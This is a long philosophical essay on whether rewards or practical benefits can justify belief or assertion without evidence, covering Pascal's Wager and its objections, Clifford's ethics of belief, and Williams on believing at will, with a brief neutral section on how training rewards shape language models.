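# Pragmatic arguments for belief: can a reward justify believing or asserting something without evidence?

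## What counts as a reason to believe

A pragmatic argument for belief is an argument for believing a proposition because of the benefits of believing it. Unlike most arguments for a belief, it offers no grounds for thinking the proposition true. The best-known example is Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that belief in God is the better bet even for someone who thinks God's existence unlikely. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) recounts, the modern dispute over such arguments usually starts from W. K. Clifford's 1877 essay, which condemned all belief on insufficient evidence, and William James's 1896 reply, which defended some of it.

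People usually don't have to choose between believing what is true and believing what benefits them. For example, true beliefs about where the walls are help people avoid walking into them. Reisner (2016), in *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief*, treats this convergence as the normal case. The dispute is about the exceptions, such as an extreme case that Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025) describe in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*. A demon who is plainly able to carry out his threats tells you that your family will suffer endless torture unless you believe that 2+2=5. You have no evidence for this belief and conclusive evidence against it. Still, one false belief about arithmetic seems far less bad than your family's torture, and many people are somewhat inclined to say that you ought to believe it.

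Exceptions can also arise in everyday life, without any demon. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, a parent comes home to a suspicious smell, and the teenage son says he has been burning incense. The parent has moderate evidence of drug use, but also knows that seeing the son as a habitual drug user would damage their relationship. It may then be prudent for the parent to form no view about the source of the smell, or even to believe the son's explanation.

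Such cases leave open whether the benefit is a reason to believe the proposition, or only a reason for something related, such as wanting to believe it or arranging to be hypnotised. The question about speech is separate, though easily confused with the one about belief. If the demon demanded only that you say "2+2=5" aloud, you could do so at once without changing your mind. Whether a reward can justify saying something without evidence depends on matters such as honesty and the listener's trust, which do not arise for a belief you keep to yourself.

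### Evidence and benefit

An evidential reason for believing a proposition is a consideration that bears on whether the proposition is true. Reisner gives a deliberately general schema: a fact *f* is an evidential reason for a person to believe *p* just in case *f* is evidence for *p*. The philosopher Gilbert Harman offered a more specific version, on which *f* is such a reason when *p* is more probable given *f* than given that *f* does not hold:

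P(*p* | *f*) > P(*p* | not-*f*)

Reisner prefers to leave the account of evidence open, but Harman's inequality makes it easy to see that an evidential reason can be weak. Suppose it rains one time in five when dark clouds appear, and less often when they don't. The clouds are then a reason to believe that it will rain, but they support being only about 20% confident of rain, as Fogal points out about a similar case in *Reasons and Belief*. Evidence can also mislead, and a person with strong evidence for a falsehood has strong evidential reason to believe it.

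A practical reason for belief is a benefit of holding the belief, treated as a reason to hold it. The benefit may be prudential, meaning it serves the believer's own interests, or moral, as when other people's lives depend on what the believer thinks.

Fogal compares the demon's threat with a second case about the same sum. On 1 April, the world's leading mathematician calls a news conference and announces a proof that 2+2=5. The announcement is a well-staged joke, and it spreads on social media. Some people who see it have an evidential reason, however weak, to believe that 2+2=5, because a mathematician's announcement is normally some indication of what is true in mathematics. The demon's victim has no evidential reason, because the threat has no bearing on arithmetic. If the threat is a reason to believe anything, it is a purely practical one.

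### Belief, confidence, acceptance and assertion

The word "believe" covers several states, and a reason for one may not be a reason for another. Outright belief is taking a proposition to be true, which at a given moment you either do or don't. Credence is degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means you think the proposition is as likely to be true as false.

According to Fogal, someone who believes a proposition outright usually uses it as a premise in reasoning, acts on it, is ready to assert it, and treats the question as closed. A host who believes outright that there is beer in the fridge offers a guest one, while a host with a credence of 0.7 says that there is probably some and goes to look. Even a very high credence may fall short of outright belief. In an example philosophers often use, you can be almost certain that your lottery ticket will lose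 without regarding the matter as settled. In ordinary speech, people also use "believe" to report a best guess, as when a passenger tells a taxi driver, "I believe my flight leaves from terminal 7, but let me check."

Bribes and threats are usually aimed at outright belief. The demon is unlikely to relent because your credence in 2+2=5 has crept from almost nothing to 0.1. Evidence bears first on credence, in Fogal's view, and it supports outright belief only indirectly, by adding to a total that may or may not be enough to justify taking the proposition as true. (Not everyone describes the relation this way, but the difference in what the two sorts of reason are typically reasons *for* is hard to miss once he has pointed it out.)

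To accept a proposition is to take it as a working premise in deliberation and action, whether or not you believe it. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, gives the example of a lawyer who thinks, on the evidence, that her client is guilty, but accepts his innocence for the trial. She can drop the premise when she has brunch with friends, whereas it would be very odd to take up and drop a belief in this way. Acceptance is also voluntary in a way that belief seems not to be, and practical considerations such as professional duty are ordinary reasons for it.

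Soter suggests that many of the cases philosophers describe as practical reasons for belief may really involve acceptance. This is somewhat plausible in the case of an athlete facing long odds, who might get what she needs by planning and running on the premise that she will win. It helps less with the case of the demon, who requires belief and will not accept a working premise instead.

To assert a proposition is to put it forward to someone else as true. Assertion is an act, so a speaker can perform it for almost any motive, and can do so without believing or accepting the proposition. For example, a liar who tells a creditor that the money is in the post neither believes it nor relies on it in her own plans.

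### A good reason and the reason someone has

Philosophers use "reason" for two things that often coincide. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a response. A motivating reason is the consideration on which a person actually bases her response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which is her motivating reason but not a normative one.

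The same distinction applies to belief. Someone might read a reliable forecast of rain, ignore it, and then come to believe it will rain because her horoscope mentioned water. The forecast gives her a good reason for her belief, but it is not the reason she holds it.

Practical considerations seem much better able to motivate you to acquire a belief than to serve as your basis for it. Suppose someone offers you $1,000,000 to believe that 2+2=5. As Quanbeck and Worsnip explain in setting out the objection, the offer could lead you to swallow a drug that would produce the belief. But it apparently cannot be your basis for concluding that 2+2=5, in the way that a proof could. Some philosophers infer that the money is no reason to believe the proposition at all, and is at most a reason to cause yourself to believe it. Others reject this inference, and much of the literature is about who is right.

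### Two kinds of pragmatic argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* gives pragmatic arguments in general the following form:

1. Doing *A* brings about *B*, or helps to.
2. It is in your interest that *B* should come about.
3. So you have a reason to do *A*.

A moral version replaces the second premise with the claim that *B* is morally desirable. When the argument concerns belief, *A* is an action that leads to believing, since most philosophers doubt that anyone can just decide to believe. The same entry describes a case in which extraterrestrials will destroy the Earth unless you acquire a belief for which you lack adequate evidence, and they supply a pill that produces it. According to the entry, you ought to take the pill, and few readers will disagree. But taking a pill is an action, so it takes further argument to show that the aliens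 have given you a reason to believe the proposition. Someone who thinks that only evidence can be a reason for belief may agree that you ought to take the pill and still deny that you have such a reason.

Pragmatic arguments for belief can be truth-dependent or truth-independent. In a truth-dependent argument, the believer benefits only if the belief is true. Pascal's Wager is the standard example, since its promised reward exists only if God does. In a truth-independent argument, the believer benefits from holding the belief whether or not it is true. The oldest recorded pragmatic argument, in Plato's *Meno*, appears to be of this kind. Socrates says that people will be better, braver and more active if they think it right to search for what they do not know. The demon's threat is also truth-independent, because the demon spares your family for holding a belief that is certainly false.

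Truth-dependent arguments need some way of taking account of the chance that the belief is false, and the usual tool is expected utility. To find the expected utility of an act, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Suppose a ticket costs $2 and pays $15 if a fair die lands on six. You have one chance in six of ending up $13 better off and five chances in six of losing your $2. For sums this small, dollars can stand in for value, so the expected utility of buying the ticket is

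(1/6 × 13) + (5/6 × −2) = 0.50

Not buying has an expected utility of 0. The rule is to choose the act with the greatest expected utility, so you should buy the ticket. You can buy it while correctly believing that you will probably lose.

Now replace the ticket with a belief. For $2 you can take a pill that makes you believe outright, until the die stops rolling, that it will land on six. A scanner confirms that you have the belief, and an eccentric pays you $15 if the die does land on six. The figures are the same as before, so the recommendation is to take the pill, even though the chance of a six, given your evidence, is only one in six. If the prize were $9, the expected utility would be −$0.50 and you should refuse.

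That argument is truth-dependent. It becomes truth-independent if the eccentric pays $15 for the belief however the die lands. You are then certain to gain $13, whatever the probability of a six. A belief can therefore have the higher expected utility even when the evidence makes it improbable, and in the truth-independent case the evidence makes no difference to the result.

### Language models and training rewards

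Rewards also help produce the answers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model has a large set of numerical parameters, fitted to a great deal of text, which it uses to assign a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. It generates an answer one piece at a time. Developers train the model further by scoring its outputs and adjusting the parameters to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. The score is the training reward. In preference training, the reward is derived from people's judgements of which of several answers is better; the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Unlike the demon's threat, which you can think about and respond to, a training reward changes the parameters whether or not the model represents the reward.

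### The main positions

Evidentialism, in the sense that matters here, is the view that only evidential reasons are reasons for belief; some authors call it anti-pragmatism. Pragmatism is the view that some or all reasons for belief are practical, and it is distinct from the wider American philosophical movement of the same name. Quanbeck and Worsnip take over a division of pragmatism into three kinds from the philosopher Selim Berker:

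- Austere pragmatists hold that practical reasons are the only genuine reasons for belief, and that the demands of evidence have no more authority than the rules of chess or etiquette.
- Interactionist pragmatists hold that practical and evidential reasons are both genuine, and that both help to determine what a person ought to believe overall.
- Separatist pragmatists hold that both are genuine, but that nobody can weigh one against the other to reach an overall verdict.

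Quanbeck and Worsnip's own view, permissivist pragmatism, is that practical considerations can decide between attitudes when the evidence permits more than one.

Pragmatic encroachment is the view that practical considerations affect whether evidence justifies a belief, most commonly by changing how much evidence the belief needs. On this view, a stranger's remark that a train stops at Foxboro might justify a holidaymaker in believing it, but not someone whose career depends on getting there. Leary treats this as separate from the dispute between pragmatists and their opponents, since a person could think that high stakes raise the standard of evidence and still deny that a bribe is ever a reason to believe anything.

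## Pascal's Wager

The French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal left the *Pensées* as unfinished notes when he died in 1662. The Wager is in a note headed "Infinite—nothing", written in every direction on both sides of two pieces of paper, and scholars still disagree about how to read parts of it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, the philosopher Alan Hájek finds four arguments in the note, and people usually mean the third when they speak of "Pascal's Wager".

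Pascal says that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but that you have to live either as a believer or not, so you are already betting one way or the other. In the four arguments, he tries to show that God is the better bet, not to prove that God exists.

### The four arguments

Pascal starts with the outcomes. "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing."

| | God exists | God does not exist |
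|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | You gain everything | Life as it was |
| Wager against God | Misery | Life as it was |

One option superdominates another when its worst outcome is at least as good as the other's best outcome, and it does strictly better in at least one possible situation. Here the worst that can happen to someone who wagers for God is life as it was, which is also the best that can happen to someone who wagers against. So it seems you should wager for God, and no probabilities are needed to show it. (Someone who is certain that there is no God can ignore the left-hand column, and has no reason to prefer either row.)

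Pascal then imagines an opponent who objects that he may be wagering too much. A religious life takes time and rules out some pleasures, and if there is no God, the believer gets nothing in return for giving these up. The two outcomes on the right are no longer equal, so superdominance fails.

Pascal's answer is to weigh the stake against the prize. He treats God's existence as an even chance, like the toss of a coin, and your life as the stake. If the prize were two lives, the bet would be fair, and if it were three you would be foolish to refuse:

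(1/2 × 2) − 1 = 0

(1/2 × 3) − 1 = 0.5

The real prize is an eternity of happy life, so the case for betting is far stronger. The weak point is the assumption that God is as likely to exist as not, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called "a monstrous premiss". Not knowing which of two things is true doesn't make them equally likely. Many readers don't think the evidence for and against God is evenly balanced, and this second argument gives them no reason to bet.

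The third argument does not require an even chance of winning. Pascal argues that if the prize is infinite and the stake is finite, you should bet on God whenever you have a real chance of winning. In modern notation, let *p* be your probability that God exists, and let *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ be any finite values.

| | God exists (*p*) | God does not exist (1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
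| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

The expected utilities are

Wager for God: (*p* × ∞) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*₁) = ∞

Wager against God: (*p* × *f*₂) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*₃) = a finite number

Infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinite, and adding or subtracting a finite amount makes no difference. So the result is the same whether you think God's existence is probable or give it one chance in a billion. Some readers replace *f*₂ with minus infinity, to represent hell. Hájek thinks the text points to a finite loss, because Pascal describes God's justice towards the outcast as less vast than his mercy towards the elect. The third argument has the same conclusion on either reading. The conclusion also holds if God helps people to wager, which would make your wagering some evidence that he exists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* explains.

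At the end of the note, Pascal adds that those who wager for God will gain in this life too. They will be honest, humble and grateful, will be sincere friends, and won't miss the glory and luxury they give up. If that is right, the believer does better whether or not God exists, because even the worst result of wagering for God, a better life on earth, beats the best result of wagering against him, an ordinary life on earth.

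This last argument works even on someone who thinks God's existence is impossible because, unlike the truth-dependent third argument, it promises a truth-independent benefit. But it succeeds only if the believer's life is better in a world without God. That could easily vary from person to person, since one convert might make friends in a congregation while another might lose her family.

### If the prize is finite

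Suppose that wagering against God has a value of 0 whether or not he exists. Wagering for God costs you 10 units if he does not exist, and brings you 990 if he does. The expected utility of wagering for God is then

990*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 1000*p* − 10

This is greater than 0 only if *p* is greater than 0.01, so you should wager for God if and only if you think there is more than a one in a hundred chance that he exists. Increasing the prize to 99,990 lowers the threshold to one in ten thousand.

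| Probability that God exists | Expected utility, prize of 990 | Expected utility, prize of 99,990 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 4,990 |
| 0.001 | −9 | 90 |
| 0.00001 | −9.99 | −9 |

For any finite prize, some probability of God's existence is too small to make wagering the better choice. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, points out that this need not be a serious problem for the wager's defenders. Only finitely many people will ever live, so there is a lowest probability among those who give God's existence a positive, non-infinitesimal probability. If that lowest probability were one in a million, any prize above 9,999,990 would make wagering the better choice for all of them.

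The difficulty is that anybody can promise a very large prize. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, a recent survey, Hájek and Jackson retell a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and offers in return to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will do this is only one in 10 quadrillion. But the expected gain is still 100 happy days, and the money in the wallet is worth only one happy day to him, so he hands it over.

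Most people think that he should have kept his wallet. One way to get that result is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Hájek and Jackson report recent arguments against doing so, including Petra Kosonen's argument that it exposes people to a series of bets on which they are guaranteed to lose money. Hayden Wilkinson goes further and defends the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good can be better than a certain but smaller one. The dispute is unresolved, but it matters less to the Wager than it might seem, because many people who doubt that God exists give his existence a probability of 5% or 10%, which nobody would propose to round down to zero.

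### Rival gods

Pascal presumably had the God of Catholicism in mind, but his table works equally well for other religions. In 1746 Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way. The philosopher J. L. Mackie later added that the Anabaptists, the Mormons, or the worshippers of Kali or Odin might turn out to be right about how to be saved. James Cargile showed that the number of possible gods is unlimited, since for every real number *x* we can imagine a god who would rather contemplate *x* than do anything else.

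The problem gets worse if the rival gods also punish people. In *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, Jackson and Rogers set out a table in which Christianity and Islam each offer infinite reward to their own followers and infinite punishment to everyone else. The expected utility of believing either one includes the sum ∞ + (−∞), which is undefined, so the calculation cannot rank them. In this table, atheism still looks like the worst choice, because it leads to infinite punishment if either religion is true. But Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober pointed out that undiscovered laws of nature might give atheists eternal pleasure after death and believers eternal pain. If this has even the slightest probability, the expected utility of atheism is undefined as well.

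George Schlesinger replied that when several options have infinite expected utility, you should choose the one whose prize you are most likely to get. Defenders of the Wager then have to explain why Pascal's God is more probable than his rivals. Jeff Jordan suggests dismissing outlandish gods because no tradition supports them. That may rule out Cargile's gods, but it gives a Catholic no reason to dismiss Islam. James Franklin argues that the Parisians Pascal was addressing took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Paul Saka answers that these Parisians knew about Judaism, Islam and several kinds of Protestantism.

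William Lycan and Schlesinger appeal to simplicity instead. When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists prefer the simplest. Lycan and Schlesinger think that a perfect being is the simplest god to suppose, because all the traditional attributes of God follow from perfection, whereas other gods have peculiarities that need specifying separately. Even if this is right, it isn't obvious that a perfect being would save only those who wager for him. Nicholas Rescher considers a forgiving God who gives everyone the infinite reward, in which case you gain nothing by wagering.

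Paul Bartha offers a more technical reply, in which he treats the Wager as a series of decisions. After each decision, you adjust your probability for each god in proportion to how good a bet that god seemed, much as natural selection increases the share of fitter variants in a population. Bartha thinks an assignment of probabilities is worth adopting only if it is stable under this process, and he shows that some assignments are. An evidentialist will object to basing how likely you think a god is to exist on how good a bet that god seems.

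### Doubts about the probability and the prize

The third argument doesn't work if you give God's existence a probability of 0. By the usual convention ∞ × 0 = 0, so you only have to compare *f*₁ with *f*₃, two ways of living in a world without God. Some atheists think they are entitled to this certainty because the idea of an all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good being is, in their view, contradictory. Hájek and Jackson doubt that anyone's reasoning on the subject is reliable enough to justify certainty. They compare the question to Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false, but nobody can currently be certain which.

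You might also decline to give a probability. Pascal says that reason can decide nothing here, and perhaps someone with no evidence either way should not even claim that the chances are equal. Without a probability to multiply by infinity, the third argument fails. The first and fourth arguments do not use probabilities, so this objection does not affect them. Hájek has argued that the third argument also fails for people whose probability is a vague range that includes 0.

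Other critics object to the infinite prize. Standard versions of expected utility theory include a condition called continuity, which implies that if you prefer salvation to a dollar, and a dollar to nothing, then some gamble between salvation and nothing is worth exactly a dollar to you. If salvation has infinite value, no such gamble exists, because any chance of salvation above zero, even one in a trillion, is better than the dollar, and a zero chance is worse. So a defender of the Wager has to give up continuity or make the prize finite. Making the prize finite may be reasonable anyway, since humans might be able to enjoy only a finite reward.

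Another objection, from William James, is that God might not give the prize to people who believe only to get it. Schlesinger replied that if wanting salvation is greed, it is a noble kind. The prize's infinite value also partly answers the objection, because becoming a mercenary believer still has infinite expected utility as long as there is some chance that God accepts such believers. But God might instead reward honest doubters and turn away everyone who calculated, and this possibility brings back the problem of rival gods.

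### Mixed strategies

The objections so far have been to Pascal's premises. In 1986 Antony Duff argued that the conclusion doesn't follow even if the premises are true, and Hájek developed the point. Suppose you toss a fair coin, intending to wager for God if it lands heads and against him if it lands tails. By Pascal's own reckoning, heads gives you an infinite expectation and tails a finite one. The expected utility of tossing the coin is therefore

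(1/2 × ∞) + (1/2 × a finite number) = ∞

Wagering for God outright has infinite expected value. So does wagering for God only if your lottery ticket wins, since a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite reward still has infinite expected value. A strategy like this, in which chance decides between two options, is called a mixed strategy.

Even without tossing a coin, if you ignore the Wager and go for a beer, there is some small chance that you will end up wagering for God anyway, so going for a beer also has infinite expected utility. Hájek concludes that Pascal's premises make everything you might do equally good. Disbelieving those premises may not help. If you give even a tiny probability to their all being true, multiplying it by infinity seems to create the same problem for your own decisions.

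The obvious reply is that tossing a coin halves your chance of salvation. *Common objections to Pascal's wager* (2012) makes this reply by adopting a rule like Schlesinger's: among options with infinite expected utility, prefer the one most likely to produce the infinite reward. Hájek finds the rule plausible, but it is an extra premise that Pascal never states. Under the standard rule of maximising expected utility, all these options are tied.

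Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, tried to save the original argument without an extra rule. Suppose you decide to believe in God if a die lands on 1, and you roll another number. You are back where you started, so if it was rational to roll the first time, it is rational to roll again, and to keep rolling until you get a 1. With probability 1, you eventually will. Since you know you will end up believing, Monton says, you should skip the rolling and believe now.

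Robertson's answer, in 2012, was to change the dice. Roll a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided die, then a 16-sided die, and so on, wagering for God if any of them lands on 1. Each roll gives you a positive chance of an infinite reward, but the chances shrink quickly. The probability of never rolling a 1 is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …

After one, two and three rolls, this product is 3/4, 2/3 and 5/8, and it approaches 1/2 as the rolls continue. So even if you rolled forever, you would have only an even chance of becoming a believer.

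Easwaran and Monton replied in the same year that an infinite series of rolls could in principle fit into a very short time if each was fast enough. You would then have to decide what to do next, and by Monton's reasoning you should roll again. They proved that if you use such a strategy at uncountably many moments (too many to list, even in an infinite list), the probability that you end up wagering for God is 1. They concede, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that nobody could physically do this, but they think you should still do what an idealised version of yourself, who could do it, would eventually do.

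The mathematics on both sides may be right, but Monton's argument works only if it is irrational to stop rolling. Hájek had already observed in an endnote that after a losing toss your expectation is still infinite, whatever you do next. Monton compares the losing toss to a losing raffle ticket, which is worth nothing after the draw. The comparison holds for the toss, but not for the rest of your life, in which you might still come to believe. Monton concedes at the end of his paper that if you have some chance of coming to believe in God without trying, his argument gives you no incentive to try.

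In 2024 Hájek added another version of the objection. If you are still deciding whether to wager and think that you might, your expected utility is already infinite, so you may as well go on deliberating. Some philosophers deny that you can rationally assign probabilities to your own choice while deliberating, in which case the expected utility of deliberating is undefined. But this doesn't rescue the Wager, because the infinite expected utility of wagering is not greater than an undefined one.

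### Repairs

Clearly, a 90% chance of salvation is better than a 10% chance, and a theory that says otherwise needs changing. Jackson and Rogers add that an eternity of ecstasy is better than an eternity of mild contentment, although both are infinite goods. They conclude that the mixed-strategies objection reveals a fault in how the Wager represents infinity, and that its basic idea survives. There are several ways of correcting the fault:

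- Hájek considers giving salvation the value ω, taken from the surreal numbers, a system devised by the mathematician John Conway. ω is greater than every ordinary number, but unlike ∞ it gets smaller when you halve it. The coin toss is then worth about half as much as wagering outright.
- He also considers measuring the long-run average. If salvation gives you one unit of happiness a day forever, its average is 1, while a finite life followed by nothing has an average of 0. The expected value of wagering outright is *p*, and that of tossing the coin is *p*/2.
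- Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, replaces utilities with relative utilities, which measure how much better one option is than a baseline, as a proportion of how much better another option is. The aim is to let probabilities count even when the prize is infinitely good.

Hájek doubts that Pascal could accept either of the first two repairs. Pascal held that adding one to infinity does not increase it, which suits his view that nothing could be better than salvation. But ω + 1 is greater than ω, and an average of 2 is greater than an average of 1, so under either repair something could be better than salvation. Hájek sees a dilemma for any version of the Wager. If halving the value of salvation makes no difference, the coin toss is as good as wagering. If halving it does make a difference, then apparently adding to it will too. Jackson and Rogers are happy to give up the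 claim that salvation is the best possible thing. That seems a minor loss for anyone who wants to know what to do rather than to interpret Pascal.

Jackson and Rogers also propose their own repair, which assumes that the happiness or suffering at any one moment is finite. They calculate the expected utility of each religion over longer and longer periods and see what ratio the totals approach. Their example is an imaginary man called Peter, who gives atheism a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest among seven simplified religious views. Over 100 years, atheism is his best choice. Over 100 trillion years it is Buddhism, and as the period increases without limit it is Islam, although he gives Islam a probability of only 0.03. Islam beats Mormonism and Hinduism, which he considers just as likely as Islam, only because its hell is twice as bad in the example.

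The figures are invented, but they show how this repair changes Pascal's argument. Peter has a reason to care about infinite rewards and punishments, and the coin toss no longer ties with a firm choice. But his decision depends on how probable he thinks each religion is and how severe a punishment it threatens. If someone rewrote a religion's scriptures to make hell more painful, that religion would become a better choice unless the change also made it less credible, which would be odd.

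### How to wager

Pascal knew that most people cannot simply decide to believe in God. His imaginary opponent protests that he is made in such a way that he cannot believe. Pascal tells him to start as other converts did, by acting as if he believed, taking holy water and having masses said. He says this will weaken the passions that stand in the way of faith and "deaden your acuteness" (in French, *vous abêtira*, literally "will make you a beast").

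On this reading, "wagering for God" means adopting a way of life that fosters belief and keeping to it for the rest of your life. This is more like a course of treatment than the pill in the examples above, and it may not work. Jackson and Rogers suggest multiplying the prize by the probability of success. In the finite example, a person with a 5% credence in God and a prize of 990 had an expected gain of 40. If she has only a 50% chance of coming to believe, and a failed attempt costs her the same 10 units, her expected gain falls to 15. Some followers of Pascal would put it higher, because they think God would reward a sincere effort even if it failed.

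Others think one can wager on God without believing in him. Hájek and Jackson distinguish wagering by believing in God from wagering by acting as if he exists or by making a religious commitment. The second kind requires only what Soter calls acceptance. If acceptance satisfies God, the Wager is not an argument for belief.

### What the calculation leaves open

Once you have a table, a probability and a rule for choosing, you can calculate which option is best. You can also prove that some combinations of the three don't work, as with the coin toss. But mathematics cannot determine what salvation is worth, which gods to include, or whether the rule for choosing actions is also a rule for forming beliefs.

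Decision theory is about practical rationality, or how well your choices serve your ends. Hájek and Jackson note that you could accept that wagering is rational in this sense and still ask whether it is a rational way to seek the truth, or whether it is morally permissible. Clifford thought that believing without sufficient evidence harms society by making people credulous. Pascal himself allows that you may have to "renounce reason" to follow his advice.

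Suppose the woman with a 5% credence accepts the finite calculation and starts going to Mass. As with the aliens' pill, an evidentialist can agree that she has a good reason to go but deny that her expected gain is a reason to believe that God exists. A pragmatist can accept the same figures and hold that the gain is a reason for the belief itself.

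## The case that only evidence can justify belief

An evidentialist who approves of going to Mass for the expected gain must still explain why that gain is not a reason to believe. Clifford gave a moral explanation, arguing that believing without enough evidence harms people. Most later evidentialists argue instead that the nature of belief prevents a reward from being a reason for it.

### Clifford's shipowner

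Clifford was an English mathematician and, according to Bivona's *On W. K. Clifford and 'The Ethics of Belief,' 11 April 1876*, the youngest member of the Metaphysical Society, a Victorian debating club. He presented his argument there in 1876 and published a different version in the *Contemporary Review* the following January.

In the 1877 essay, a shipowner is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old, was never very sound, and has often needed repairs. He worries that it is unsafe and thinks that perhaps he ought to have it overhauled, at great expense. Instead he talks himself out of his doubts. He dismisses "ungenerous suspicions" about the honesty of builders and contractors, and acquires a "sincere and comfortable conviction" that the ship is safe. He watches it leave with a light heart, and collects the insurance money when it sinks in mid-ocean.

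Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths. The owner's sincerity is no defence, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. Clifford then changes the ending so that the ship is sound and everyone arrives safely. He thinks the owner is just as guilty in this version, because his guilt depends on how he came by the belief, not on whether it turned out to be true.

Most readers will agree that the owner is guilty, but it is less clear that he is guilty of *believing* something, because he also sent out a doubtful ship without inspecting her. If he had believed she was safe and paid for an inspection anyway, few people would blame him much. Schmidt (2021), in *On believing indirectly for practical reasons*, points out that Clifford headed this part of the essay "The Duty of Inquiry" and blamed the owner at least partly for failing to inquire. Inquiring is an action,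 and both sides agree that there are moral reasons for actions.

Clifford's general conclusion is that nobody may ever "believe anything upon insufficient evidence", however trivial the belief. Ziska (2015), in *Belief, Rationality, and Truth*, finds three grounds for it in the essay:

- Beliefs that rest on insufficient evidence are likely to be false, and people who act on false beliefs are likely to do harm.
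- Even if nobody acts on such a belief, it encourages others like it, and somebody will act on those.
- Even if the belief is true, it makes the believer and other people more credulous.

Clifford's point about credulity is the one that still applies when the shipowner's ship arrives safely. He thought that a society which lost the habit of testing things would "sink back into savagery". The Spectator quoted the passage on 6 January 1877 and said he had dwelt at length "with much unction and more eloquence on the sin of credulity".

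All three grounds concern the consequences of believing, so they fit poorly with the view that consequences are never reasons for belief. Schmidt mentions two philosophers who have called Clifford a closet pragmatist. If an unfounded belief is wrong because it does harm, then one that does far more good than harm ought to be permissible. Believing that 2+2=5 to save your family from the demon might make you slightly more credulous, but it is very unlikely to return society to savagery. Clifford's argument shows at most that there is nearly always a moral, and therefore practical, reason against believing without evidence.

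According to Ziska, philosophers now rarely defend evidentialism on moral grounds. Many present it as an account of rational belief, which leaves open whether you ought always to be rational. H. H. Price, for example, thought that believing without regard to the evidence was not "wicked", though it might be against your long-term interests. An evidentialist needs a different kind of argument to show that a benefit is never a reason to believe.

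### Believing at will

David Hume thought that human beings just happen to be unable to believe things at will. *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception* compares this with our inability to control hiccups. On Hume's view, there could have been creatures who believed whatever they liked. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in his 1973 essay *Deciding to believe* that the nature of belief makes such creatures impossible.

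Williams argued that it is impossible to acquire beliefs at will. Suppose an eccentric offers you a prize for believing that the number of stars in the galaxy is even, and you will yourself to believe it. To believe it is to take it to be true. But if you can acquire beliefs at will, you know that you can acquire them whether or not they are true, and that you would now think the number was odd if the prize had been for that. Williams thought that you could not, in full consciousness, know this and still regard your state as a belief about the stars. So you would have to think that you had not acquired the belief at will. The same would be true every time you used the power, so you could never know that you had it. But Williams thought that anyone who had the power would have to know that they did, so no one could have it.

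Both stages of this argument are open to doubt. People sometimes seem to keep a belief while admitting that they have no good grounds for it, as a football supporter might admit that only loyalty makes him think his team will win. If that is possible, our inability to believe at will may be contingent. You might also know that you sometimes believe at will, perhaps because your friends have seen you do it, without recognising any particular belief as an example, just as you can be sure that some of your memories are false without knowing which.

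Even if Williams was right, his argument doesn't rule out slower methods of acquiring a belief, such as Pascal's holy water and masses. Fogal reports that philosophers almost all agree that people generally lack direct control over what they believe but have a good deal of indirect control. You can choose, for practical reasons, whether to look into a question, how much evidence to gather and how carefully to think about it. The philosopher William Alston distinguished doing something to bring about a definite result from doing something that will have one of a range of results. Someone worried about a mole can choose to find out whether it is cancerous, but she can't choose to find out that it is harmless. If she wants to believe that it is harmless whatever the truth, she will need a less impartial method, such as avoiding doctors and reading cheerful stories.

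Schmidt describes a proposal by Miriam McCormick that we can control some beliefs without using such methods or explicitly deciding to believe. McCormick compares this control to our control over each step of a walk. You take each step for a reason, although you don't stop to decide on it.

Soter distinguishes control over forming a belief from control over its effects. As Fogal explains, Soter compares beliefs with emotions. A threat automatically makes you afraid, and evidence automatically changes what you believe. Once you have the fear or the belief, it affects what you notice, remember, infer and plan. You may be unable to stop fearing a dog, but you can still make yourself walk past it. Soter argues that people can interrupt a belief's effects just as directly and deliberately, and can do so for moral or practical reasons. For example, a juror who has heard that the defendant has a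 criminal record can't choose to stop believing it, but she can try to keep it out of her reasoning about the verdict.

People use this sort of control whenever they lie or reason from a hypothesis. But the juror still believes that the defendant has a record, so she has not done what a bribe to change her belief would require. Soter also considers a person who commits herself to an alternative and keeps redirecting all the usual effects of what she believes. Whether she would still have the original belief depends on how much of believing consists in those effects, and philosophers disagree about that.

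### Why "ought implies can" is not enough

One argument starts from the principle that "ought" implies "can": if nobody can believe something just because believing it would be beneficial, then nobody ever ought to. Thomas Kelly compares belief to height in a passage quoted in Reisner's *The possibility of pragmatic reasons for belief* (2008). Kelly is confident that he is better off at his actual height than he would be two feet shorter, but nobody would call it more rational for him to be one height than another. A plausible explanation is that he has no control over his height.

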